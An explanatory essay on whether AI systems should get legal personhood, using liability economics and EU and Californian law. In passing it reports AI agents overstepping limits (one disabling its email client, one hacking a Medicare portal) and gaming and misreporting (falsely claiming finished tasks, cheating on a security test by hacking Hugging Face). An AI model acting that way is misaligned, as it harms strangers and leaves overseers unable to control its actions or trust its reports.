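# Legal Personhood for AI Systems and the Incentives to Manage Risk

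## What legal personhood is and how liability encourages care

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Every human being has it, and so do companies, states, universities and a few more unusual entities. Some lawmakers and scholars propose giving it to AI systems, or to companies that AI systems run, so that these entities could own money, sign contracts and pay damages when they cause harm. Others want legislatures to rule this out in advance. Much of the disagreement is about incentives. The people who now have reason to pay for testing an AI system, monitoring it and switching it off when it goes wrong might have less reason to do so if the system itself could be sued in their place.

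According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system anywhere has legal personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has addressed the matter. When an object does damage, lawyers look for the person responsible, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty boiler. In 2017, however, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls these publicity stunts.

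### A bundle of rights and duties

Lawyers divide persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are everything else the law recognizes as a person. Chesterman mentions temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador, but the company is by far the most familiar example. *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) explains that personhood lets a company make contracts, own and sell assets, and file lawsuits in its own name. Before companies were separate legal persons, a firm was legally just its owners, and anyone who won a case against it could claim everything they owned.

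*Law at the Speed of AI* recounts a 2016 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that existing statutes on limited liability companies already let a company's founding agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's outputs. If he is right, an AI system could direct a company without new legislation, and the company's personhood would provide most of what a special legal status for AI would.

A company is not a person in every respect. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons* that it cannot be a spouse or a child, and that EU law gives it no data protection rights. Children are persons too, but they cannot make contracts on their own initiative. For this reason, many theorists think of personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, with the adult human's set as the standard case and the others as variations on it. On a thinner view, a single right or duty is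 enough, so an animal with legal protection from cruelty would already be a person. This view fits badly with how people use the word, and it helps little with AI, where the disputed rights and duties are fairly specific: owning assets, making contracts, suing, being sued, and paying.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society can separate the bundle of rights and duties that make up legal personhood and give an AI system only those that solve a practical problem. For example, an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. Legislatures can decide who should pay for accidents without settling whether an AI system is conscious or matters morally, as they did for companies.

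Their leading precedent is the ship. Maritime law allows a claimant to sue the vessel itself, and if the owners do not appear and settle the claim, the court can seize the vessel and sell it. The law allows this because the owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship has a mind. Alexander and colleagues argue that such a suit gives the court power over the property of absent people without making the ship a person. They seem to be right about the doctrine, but the distinction matters less for incentives than one might expect, since on either reading the claimant collects from something valuable that the owner would rather keep.

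### Three separate choices

Proposals for AI personhood often run together three decisions that a legislature could take one at a time.

One element of legal personhood is whether a victim can sue the AI entity. By itself, this only gives the victim a defendant to name, which is useful when no responsible human can be found. Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes damage.

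It also matters whether the entity has any assets. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The money might come from the entity's own earnings, from insurance, or from a minimum capital rule, which would require the entity to hold a certain sum before it starts work.

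The remaining choice is whether the AI entity's liability replaces that of the people and companies around it or is added to theirs. Legal personhood does not settle this, because existing law contains both patterns. Employees and companies are both legal persons whom a victim can sue, but an employee's employer is generally liable as well, while a company's shareholders generally are not.

Most of the dispute is about whether an AI entity's liability would add to or replace that of its developer (the firm that built the model) and its deployer (the firm that put it to work). *Operational Agency* (2026) describes supporters who think personhood would fill gaps in accountability and critics who warn that it would shield the humans who build and deploy the AI from liability. Both could be right, depending on the statute. If the entity is liable in addition to the two firms, victims have one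 more source of compensation and the firms remain liable. If it is liable instead of them, victims can collect only what the entity owns.

Legal personhood does not automatically limit shareholders' liability. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that between 1844 and 1855 English joint stock companies could incorporate, and so become legal persons, only if their shareholders kept unlimited liability. Until 1931, California held a corporation's shareholders liable for their proportionate share of its debts.

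### The rules of liability

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the standard set by the court, where care means any step that takes money or effort and makes harm less likely or less severe. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed that standard as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden was smaller than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of that loss. Product liability, the liability of producers for defective goods, combines the two rules. Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that in most American states a firm is strictly liable for defects in its products, but courts apply something close to negligence when the complaint concerns the design or a missing warning.

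Vicarious liability makes one party, the principal, pay for harm done by another, the agent. The standard case is an employer's liability for its employees. Limited liability does the opposite by shielding a company's owners, who can lose what they put into the company but do not owe its debts.

The effect of limited liability depends on who is owed money. A bank that lends to a company can check its accounts, charge more interest if its finances look weak, or insist that the owner guarantee the loan personally. A pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to do any of this, so limited liability lets the owners alone decide how much of their property the victim can reach. Because of this difference, Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability toward creditors who chose to deal with the company but remove it toward accident victims.

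Some cases fall awkwardly in between, such as a customer injured by a product she bought. The proposed test is whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal. A retailer that hires an AI entity to manage its stock probably passes, at least if it has seen the entity's accounts. Someone struck by a delivery robot plainly does not. A user who relies on an AI system's medical or financial advice did choose to deal with it, but may have had no realistic way to judge how often the advice is wrong. In that case, the user is more like the pedestrian than the bank.

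### When care is worth its cost

Economists treat accident law mainly as a way of giving people reasons to be careful, and the basic model, which Shavell sets out at length, is simple. Society bears two costs: what people spend on care, and the harm from the accidents that happen anyway. The aim is to make the sum as small as possible. Suppose that care costs *c*, that it lowers the probability of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, and that an accident does harm *h*. Then care is worth taking when

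*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *h*.

Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm without care, and a 0.5 percent chance with it. Care, which might consist of testing before release and human monitoring afterward, costs $100,000. It is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $150,000, from $200,000 to $50,000.

In the model, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident would cost 100. Spending 3 on moderate care cuts its probability from 15 percent to 10 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 5, so the care is worthwhile. Spending another 3 cuts the probability to 8 percent, which reduces the expected loss by only 2, so society is better off accepting the remaining risk.

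With no liability, the operator of the AI system spends nothing on care, because care costs $100,000 and brings it no return. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $200,000 without care and $150,000 with care ($100,000 for the precaution and $50,000 in remaining expected damages), so it takes care. Under negligence, if the court treats the precaution as the standard of care, a careful operator pays only the $100,000 and owes no damages. Both rules therefore lead the operator to take care, which is the right result. This assumes that the operator treats a 2 percent chance of losing $10 million as a cost of $200,000, and that it has $10 million to lose.

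Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only that the system caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, it must also determine what precautions the firm took and which ones it should have taken. Shavell thinks this is especially hard for research and product design, where the court has to work out what the firm could have learned at the time and what learning it would have cost. A judge might have to decide, for example, how many weeks of testing an AI model needed. Firms may overspend on the precautions they expect courts to check and neglect the others.

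Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation for their losses have little reason to be careful themselves. Where the user of an AI system can easily prevent harm, for instance by reading the output before acting on it, the usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses some or all of the claim.

### The judgment-proof problem

The operator may not be able to pay, however. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Its central observation is that such an injurer treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 regards a judgment of $100,000 the same way as one of $30,000, because he loses everything in either case.

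Now suppose the AI system is a legal person with assets of *A* and is solely liable, under strict liability. Its expected loss is 0.02 × *A* without care, and 0.005 × *A* plus the $100,000 cost of care with it. It takes care only if 0.015 × *A* exceeds $100,000, which means *A* must exceed about $6.7 million. An entity with $1 million would reduce its expected liability by just $15,000 by spending $100,000 on care, so it takes no care, even though care is as valuable to everyone else as before.

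The threshold is lower under negligence, because a careful entity is not liable. Taking care therefore saves it the full 0.02 × *A*, so it takes care once *A* exceeds $5 million. Shavell proved more generally that negligence gives poorer injurers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. The table shows the entity's expected cost in each case.

| Rule and assets | Cost without care | Cost with care | Takes care? |
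|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $100,000 | No |
| Strict liability, $10 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, $10 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, $6 million | $120,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Negligence, $6 million | $120,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, $1 million | $20,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Negligence, $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | No |

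His proof assumes that care takes effort rather than money, so it does not reduce the injurer's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) shows that the comparison between the two rules depends on this assumption. The assumption makes little difference in the present example. If the entity pays for care out of the same assets, the threshold under strict liability falls from about $6.67 million to about $6.63 million, and the threshold under negligence does not change.

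Assets of $6.7 million are enough to encourage care against a $10 million harm because the precaution costs much less than it saves. Under strict liability, the share of the harm that an entity must be able to pay equals the cost of care divided by what care saves, which is two thirds in this case. Had the precaution cost $140,000, it would still have been worth taking, but only an entity with more than $9.3 million would have taken it. The assets needed to make an entity careful therefore vary with the precaution, and an entity with shrinking assets first drops the precautions that save little more than they cost.

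Even an entity above the threshold may be unable to compensate victims fully. An entity with $7 million takes care, but if the accident happens anyway, $3 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated. Shavell distinguishes this shortfall in compensation from the loss of incentive, and the two call for different remedies. A public fund for victims, for example, would cover the $3 million without making anybody more careful.

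An owner with limited assets has the least incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which helps only in an accident whose harm far exceeds the owner's net worth. Similarly, a safeguard for an AI system might leave the chance of an accident at 2 percent but cap the harm at $2 million instead of $10 million. It would reduce expected harm by $160,000, but an AI entity with $1 million would gain nothing from it, because an accident would cost the entity its full $1 million either way.

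The assets that count are those accident victims can collect. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in an American bankruptcy, victims are paid after secured lenders, who have first claim on particular property. If an AI entity owns $8 million of computing equipment bought with a secured loan of $7 million, victims can collect only $1 million, so it behaves like the entity in the bottom rows of the table.

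This arithmetic holds only if somebody minds losing the money. In an ordinary company the shareholders do, and they can replace managers who lose it. If an AI entity has a human owner who receives its profits, that owner minds too. If it has no owner, it is much less certain that anybody minds, because that depends on how the AI system itself responds to the prospect of losing its funds.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including minimum assets, compulsory insurance and direct regulation of safety. Vicarious liability is the most relevant to personhood, because a legislature would be choosing it if it made the entity liable in addition to others. Suppose that the AI entity has $1 million and that a deployer with $20 million must pay whatever the entity cannot. The deployer then bears $9 million of the harm. Care reduces its expected payments by $135,000, from $180,000 to $45,000, so it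 is willing to pay for the precaution alone, and the entity's lack of money matters much less.

Vicarious liability works only if the principal is richer than the agent and has some control over it. Shavell contrasts a large construction firm that hires a family plumbing business with a homeowner who hires a national pest-control company. The construction firm can supervise the plumbers and pay for their mistakes, but the homeowner can't do either for the pest-control company. A bank that deploys an AI system to handle its customers' accounts resembles the construction firm. A private individual who hands a task to a system built by a large developer is closer to the homeowner, so making her vicariously liable would achieve little.

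He also mentions criminal punishment, which can deter a person who has no money left to lose. Ordinary criminal punishment is hard to use against an AI entity because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* puts it, "you cannot put an AI system in jail."

### Care and the amount of activity

Liability affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) introduced this distinction between the level of activity and the level of care. For a driver, the number of miles she drives is her level of activity, and her speed is part of her level of care. For AI systems, activity would include how many copies a firm runs and which tasks it uses them for.

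Suppose that deploying the AI system once is worth $120,000 to its owner, before any spending on care or damages. Even with proper care, the deployment costs society $150,000, made up of $100,000 for care and $50,000 in expected harm, so it should not happen. A strictly liable owner with ample assets would bear the whole cost and so would leave the system switched off. Under negligence, the same owner would spend $100,000 on care, owe no damages, and deploy the system for a profit of $20,000, while other people would bear the $50,000 in expected harm. Courts could in theory declare the deployment itself negligent, but they rarely judge whether someone does too much of an activity, because they would have to know what it was worth to that person.

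A judgment-proof entity does worse on both care and activity level. With $1 million in assets and no care, its expected cost is $20,000 even under strict liability, so it will go ahead with any deployment worth more than that. It will carry out the deployment worth $120,000 without precautions, causing $200,000 of expected harm. Safety regulation would help with the precautions, but Shavell points out that it would not remove the incentive to do too much, because a firm that follows every rule still does not pay for the harm that remains.

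## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users without machine personhood

Withholding legal personhood from AI systems is the simplest way to avoid creating judgment-proof AI entities. People and companies already make the decisions that determine how much harm an AI system does, and courts can make them pay for that harm. An AI entity would give victims another defendant, but its money would come from the same people and companies, either as capital they put in or as profits they would otherwise have taken out. If they stay fully liable, a victim who can sue them gains little from suing the entity too.

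Courts have long been able to hold an animal's owner liable for harm he never ordered, without treating the animal as a legal person. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, all at Harvard, to assign responsibility for AI systems roughly as medieval English law assigned it for dogs. One of their examples is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but under the proposal the city would still have to correct the mistake and compensate anyone it harmed.

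Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users works least well for a dangerous system that nobody controls and that no court can connect to an owner. Such a system has been compared to a wolf. Defenders of existing law can reply that some person or company launched it and had the best chance of controlling it. This reply fails if whoever launched the system is dead, bankrupt or unknown. Still, these cases do little to justify giving personhood to the many systems whose owners are easy to find.

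### Who can prevent what

The people around an AI system can take different precautions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and file storage, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. The developer of the underlying model controlled its training and built-in limits. The person who set up the agent, here called the deployer, controlled the agent's instructions, permissions and deployment settings.

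The developer and the deployer could each have prevented some of the failures. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely to try to keep something confidential. Better training might have led the model to consult a human first. The deployer could have provided a delete function or withheld permission to disable the client.

Users can also take precautions by choosing which tasks to hand over and checking the results before relying on them. Checking matters because, as Shapira and colleagues found, agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

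A developer's precautions have the widest effect because a fix in training protects people wherever the model runs, while a deployer's limits apply to one deployment and a user's attention covers one task. But the developer rarely knows what a particular deployer has connected the model to and cannot read every output before somebody acts on it.

Putting all the liability on one party is risky. If the developer always pays, a deployer can save money by not monitoring the system and leave the developer to pay for any resulting harm. If the user always pays, the developer has little reason to test beyond what its customers notice and demand.

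### Leaving the remaining harm with the manufacturer

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule that gives each party a reason to be careful. The parties are the manufacturer, a human operator with some control over the robot, and the victim. If only the operator or only the victim was careless, that party bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. If both were careless, the law can put the loss on either of them or split it, and the paper finds that this choice does not change anyone's incentives.

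An operator who expects everyone else to be careful can avoid all liability by being careful too, and would bear the whole loss otherwise. The same is true of the victim. Once both take care, the manufacturer pays for every accident that still happens, so it gains from any safety research that costs less than the harm it prevents. In their model, the manufacturer's research spending and the remaining expected harm add up to

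*r* + (*w* × *z* × *p* × *L*) / *r*,

where *r* is the research spending, *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much the victim does that exposes her to it, *p* is the probability of an accident given the care they both take, and *L* is the loss. The sum is smallest when the last dollar of research prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A manufacturer without liability pays only the first term and has no reason to spend on safety. Under the proposed rule it pays both terms, so the cheapest choice for the manufacturer is also the cheapest for society.

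Suppose 100 deployers run the system from the earlier example and all pay for the $100,000 precaution. Each still causes $50,000 of expected harm, for a total of $5 million, which the developer could halve by spending $1 million on research. Under ordinary negligence, only careless deployers are liable, so victims bear the $5 million and the developer gains nothing from the research. If the developer must pay for the remaining harm, the research reduces its expected costs from $5 million to $3.5 million.

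As under any form of strict liability, a court never has to decide how much research was enough.

Like negligence, the rule leaves careful operators with a reason to use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to correct this by charging for use, because robots can record how much work they do. In the example, the developer would charge $50,000 per deployment before the research and $25,000 after it. The deployment worth $120,000, which went ahead under negligence, would then cost its owner $150,000 or $125,000, so the owner would leave the system switched off in either case.

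The fee also explains why they would make the manufacturer, not the operator, liable for the remaining harm. A manufacturer can measure use and charge for it, but an operator who had to pay for accidents would find it hard to judge a robot's safety and reward the manufacturer for improving it.

The rule makes a careless operator liable in the manufacturer's place, so the judgment-proof problem returns for AI if that operator is too poor to pay damages. Guerra and colleagues distinguish their rule from an older proposal by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, under which the manufacturer pays when an insolvent user cannot. A legislature could combine the two, but developers would then pay for some of their customers' carelessness.

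Their main model also leaves out robots that work without any human control. With no operator to hold liable, they note, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defense if the victim was careless. AI agents that run for days on one instruction come close to this case. The model treats the manufacturer as a single firm, although one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished product. All these results are theoretical, since no country had adopted the rule when they wrote.

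### When automated systems harm each other

Manufacturer liability can fail when the people who cause accidents also suffer them. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, working paper 2019, journal version 2020) considers a collision between two driverless cars in which each traveler loses $25,000, for a total cost to society of $50,000. Without liability, each traveler bears her own $25,000 loss.

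If each manufacturer is strictly liable for harm to the other car, the manufacturer of A's car pays B $25,000 and recovers the money from A through a fee per mile. B's manufacturer compensates A for her loss. A and B therefore each still bear $25,000, as they did without liability. In one of Shavell's examples, a car buyer could pay $1,000 more for a safer car, which would reduce her own expected losses by $625 and other people's by the same amount. The safer car is worth $1,250 to society, but she does not buy it because she would receive only $625 of that benefit.

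Shavell proposes that damages be paid to the state. A then bears both her own loss and the payment to the state, $50,000 in all, which gives her the right incentive to buy a safe car and limit her mileage. People who want compensation can buy their own insurance. However, both parties to an accident would save money by hiding it. Shavell thinks this is manageable for cars because electronic systems will record their movements. Guerra and colleagues object that victims have no reason to sue if the state keeps the money.

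The result would matter for AI agents that deal with each other, such as two companies' purchasing agents that corrupt each other's records, but it is a much weaker objection when the victim is a bystander. Shavell himself thinks strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different people.

### Moving the cost by contract

Whoever the law makes liable, the parties can shift the cost through prices and indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's liability. Suppose a model is expected to cause $50,000 of harm even after the deployer has taken care. If the law makes the deployer pay for that harm, the deployer will offer $50,000 less for the model, or it will ask for an indemnity and the developer will charge $50,000 more. If the law makes the developer pay instead, the price will rise by the same $50,000. The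 legal rule therefore hardly affects which of the two firms finally bears the cost, provided that both understand the risk and that whoever promises to pay has the money.

Indemnities can also weaken incentives. A developer that promised to cover everything would remove the deployer's reason to spend $100,000 on monitoring, so the developer would be wise to make the promise conditional on monitoring.

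The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues for relying on such contracts much more. It points out that cloud computing companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses. It proposes that AI systems could negotiate the terms for each commercial use of an agent, so that a developer might take on most of a florist's risk but much less of a hospital's. Participating developers would gain protection from tort claims, which are claims for harm that do not depend on a contract. The essay accepts that this system would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks.

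A reader's comment below the essay objects that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. In the running example, if strangers bear the harm, the developer and the deployer together save $100,000 by skipping the monitoring, which adds $150,000 to the strangers' expected losses. Negotiation between the two firms won't correct this, because the strangers take no part in it. Contracts of the kind Hyperdimensional describes could include compensation for third parties, but the firms would have little reason to make it generous unless the law required them to. The law therefore first has to make one of the firms liable to strangers. The firms can then divide the cost between themselves as they like.

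Even people who have a contract may have little influence over its terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the client. A large corporate client might negotiate better terms, but an ordinary customer probably could not.

### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) comes closest to the approach described here. It revises the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products. The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, but exclude free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

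A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety.

Several companies may be liable for the same accident. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as the developer of a model inside another firm's product. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on an AI agent, or if it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. The victim can claim the full amount from any of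 the liable companies, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the others under national law. No contract can limit what the companies owe the victim, but a manufacturer may agree in advance not to recover from a small company that supplied defective software. Ordinary users are not on the list of liable parties, so national law, usually some form of negligence, determines what they owe.

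The directive covers only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. As ActuIA notes, a customer whose money an AI agent loses cannot use the directive to get the money back.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation, and one of them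 wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The AI Act sets rules for companies and fines those that break them, but fines do not compensate victims. It could still help victims indirectly, since the new product liability rules presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

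California's AB 316, a 2025 statute in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't make them strictly liable, since they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to somebody else's fault. American law has so far been fairly favorable to software companies. Hyperdimensional describes how they disclaim liability in their contracts with users, and how lawyers have struggled to establish what counts as careful software development.

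### The Medicare breach

In September 2026, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent had been working on a health research task in June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Suppose that one of the non-public files identified a patient and that she sues. Australian law would probably govern a real claim, but her case shows how the European and Californian rules would work.

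OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it built the model. If its own staff were running the agent, it was also the deployer and the user, so liability would not need to be divided among those roles. If a customer had set the task, the patient could sue the customer too, but asking an agent to do health research is hardly careless. The agency that ran the portal might be liable if its security was poor.

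In an ordinary negligence case, the patient would have to show that OpenAI skipped a precaution a reasonable company would have taken, such as blocking the agent from bypassing access controls. She would also have to show that this precaution would have prevented the break-in, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would have expected a research task to lead to a break-in, but this argument gets weaker with each incident. In July 2026, as Farrar recounts, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a company facing a similar claim today could hardly call such behavior unforeseeable.

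The European directive would spare the patient from proving carelessness. She could also argue that hacking a government portal during a research task was an obvious malfunction, and if the court agreed, it would presume a defect. But she would probably lose, because the directive's list of compensable damage does not include the exposure of confidential data. She would need something like a medically recognized psychological injury. Data protection law might give her a separate claim. The agency could not use the directive to recover the cost of investigating the breach, because it is not a natural person.

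The new rules also do not cover products already in use in June 2026. And if the agent was an internal version, OpenAI could argue that it had never placed it on the market or put it into service in the EU, which is a complete defense. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate about harm during testing, before commercial deployment. An AI agent with internet access can harm strangers whether or not anyone has bought it, so this defense looks like a gap in the European rules. Legislators could close the gap without making the agent a legal person.

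### When fault and causation are hard to prove

The most serious objection to relying on existing legal persons is that victims may be unable to prove their case against any of them. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. In Farrar's article, Weinstock similarly argues that when an agent spreads a task across thousands of subagents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

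When victims may be unable to prove their claims, incentives weaken in the same way as when the liable party lacks assets. In the running example, if victims can prove their claims only half the time, the $100,000 precaution reduces a strictly liable deployer's expected payments by just $75,000, so the deployer does not take it, however rich it is. For the deployer to take the precaution, claims must succeed at least two thirds of the time, which is also the share of the harm that an entity had to be able to pay before it would take care.

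Strict liability deals with much of the problem. If a deployer must pay for whatever its agents do, the victim does not need to show that anyone foresaw the behavior or should have prevented it. The European rules are not quite as strict, because a company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. For a model whose behavior surprises even its developers, this defense might bring back much of the argument about foreseeability. Member states may remove the defense, but they can introduce new exceptions to it only for specific categories of products and in the public interest.

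Under the European Union's directive, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what she alleges is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This moves the burden of proof to the party that understands the system, but a victim who has no idea what happened may be unable to show that her claim is likely.

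The duty to disclose evidence can help an injured person prove her case. Once her claim is plausible, the company must hand over the relevant evidence it holds, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company might respond by keeping fewer records. Under the rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, manufacturers would have a reason to keep more, because they would have to pay unless they could show that the operator or the victim had been careless. Under a rule that depends on defects, they have reasons both to keep records and to avoid keeping them, since the same log could be used to prove a customer's mistake or their own.

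*Operational Agency* suggests that courts examine the goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence about the choices of the people who built and ran it. This could help in negligence cases, where the victim has to connect the system's behavior to a human decision.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of many interacting systems. Suppose agents from five companies contribute to a market disruption that ruins a small business. Joint liability lets the owner collect all her damages from one company, but only after she shows that it is liable. If she cannot tell which agents caused the loss, she will not know whom to sue, even under strict liability.

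If each AI agent were a legal person, a victim would not have to trace the harm to a human decision, but she would still have to identify the agent that caused it. Making deployers strictly liable for their agents would also spare her from tracing the harm to a human decision, and she could collect from the deployer's assets instead of only the agent's.

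## The argument that personhood would shield the people who control the risk

Critics of AI personhood worry above all that companies would hide behind it. A deployer whose AI agent had ruined a stranger could tell the stranger to sue the agent. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, puts the insulation of AI companies from liability first in a list of likely consequences. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

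1. When an AI entity causes harm, the victim sues the entity.
2. The victim's claims against the developer, the deployer and the user then disappear or become harder to win.
3. The entity has little to lose, because it owns little and no court can send it to prison.
4. Therefore, the people and companies that could have prevented the harm gain less by preventing it.

The argument depends mainly on personhood weakening claims against everyone else, which could happen in several ways. A statute might release deployers outright. If courts treated the AI entity as an independent contractor, deployers would be released by default, because clients are generally not liable for a contractor's negligence. Limited liability would have much the same effect if the deployer owned the entity as shareholders own a company. Even if the rules stayed the same, a jury might scrutinize a company's choices less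 closely once the law recognized the AI entity as the wrongdoer.

### What the shield is worth

The AI system in the earlier example has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, or 0.5 percent if somebody spends $100,000 on care. A strictly liable deployer with $20 million would take care, at a total expected cost of $150,000. If the deployer could instead move the system into an AI entity, give the entity $1 million, and owe nothing more, spending $100,000 on care would reduce its expected liability by only $15,000. It would therefore skip the precaution and expect to lose $20,000.

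The deployer gains $130,000. Victims, whom it used to compensate in full, now expect to bear $180,000 of losses, so society as a whole is $50,000 worse off. The deployer would pay lawyers up to $130,000 to set up the entity. It would gain even more by moving its most dangerous work there, since the shield saves it more when the expected harm is larger.

Shielding deployers can also remove the developer's incentive to make its model safer. In the earlier example, 100 deployers used the same model, and a $1 million research program halved the harm that remained after they had all taken care. If the developer had to pay for that harm, the research saved it $2.5 million. Shielded deployers stop taking care, so expected harm rises to $20 million. If the research still halves the chance of an accident, it now prevents $10 million of harm, four times as much as before. But the entities' owners stand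 to lose only $2 million between them, so a safer model is worth at most $1 million to them. The developer can't charge more than that for the improvement, so it can no longer profit from the research.

A user who sets a task that harms a stranger is in much the same position as the deployer. If the AI system is her tool, a court can make her pay for negligence, and a user with enough assets will spend $100,000 on supervision to avoid $200,000 of expected damages. If the system is a separate person whom she hired, she may owe nothing whether or not she supervises it, in which case she has no financial reason to do so.

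However, the shield makes the user more careful when she is the likely victim. If she can collect only $1 million of a $10 million loss, spending $100,000 on supervision reduces her own expected losses by $135,000. If she were guaranteed full compensation, she would have no reason to spend that money. This incentive works only for users who understand the risk and can reduce it.

### An entity with nobody behind it

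Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) discusses a 2017 article in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the shield argument. They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but they expect that people would then use robots to escape the consequences of their own conduct, and that firms would design robots specifically for work with a high legal risk.

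The main cautionary example for this argument is the International Tin Council, which a group of states created as a separate legal person. The Council ran up large debts trying to corner the world tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors then tried to make the member states pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no legal basis for this because the creditors had dealt with the Council, not the states. The creditors could at least have asked for guarantees, which a stranger injured by an AI entity could not have done.

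Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are not fully satisfied by requiring developers to fund the entity, because money can be taken out as easily as it is put in. They also point out that an entity can have plenty of money and still be hard to hold to account. International courts recognized the United Nations as a legal person in the 1940s, but people it harms still have no reliable way to sue it. An AI personhood law would therefore have to settle who can sue the entity and in which court, as well as how much money it holds.

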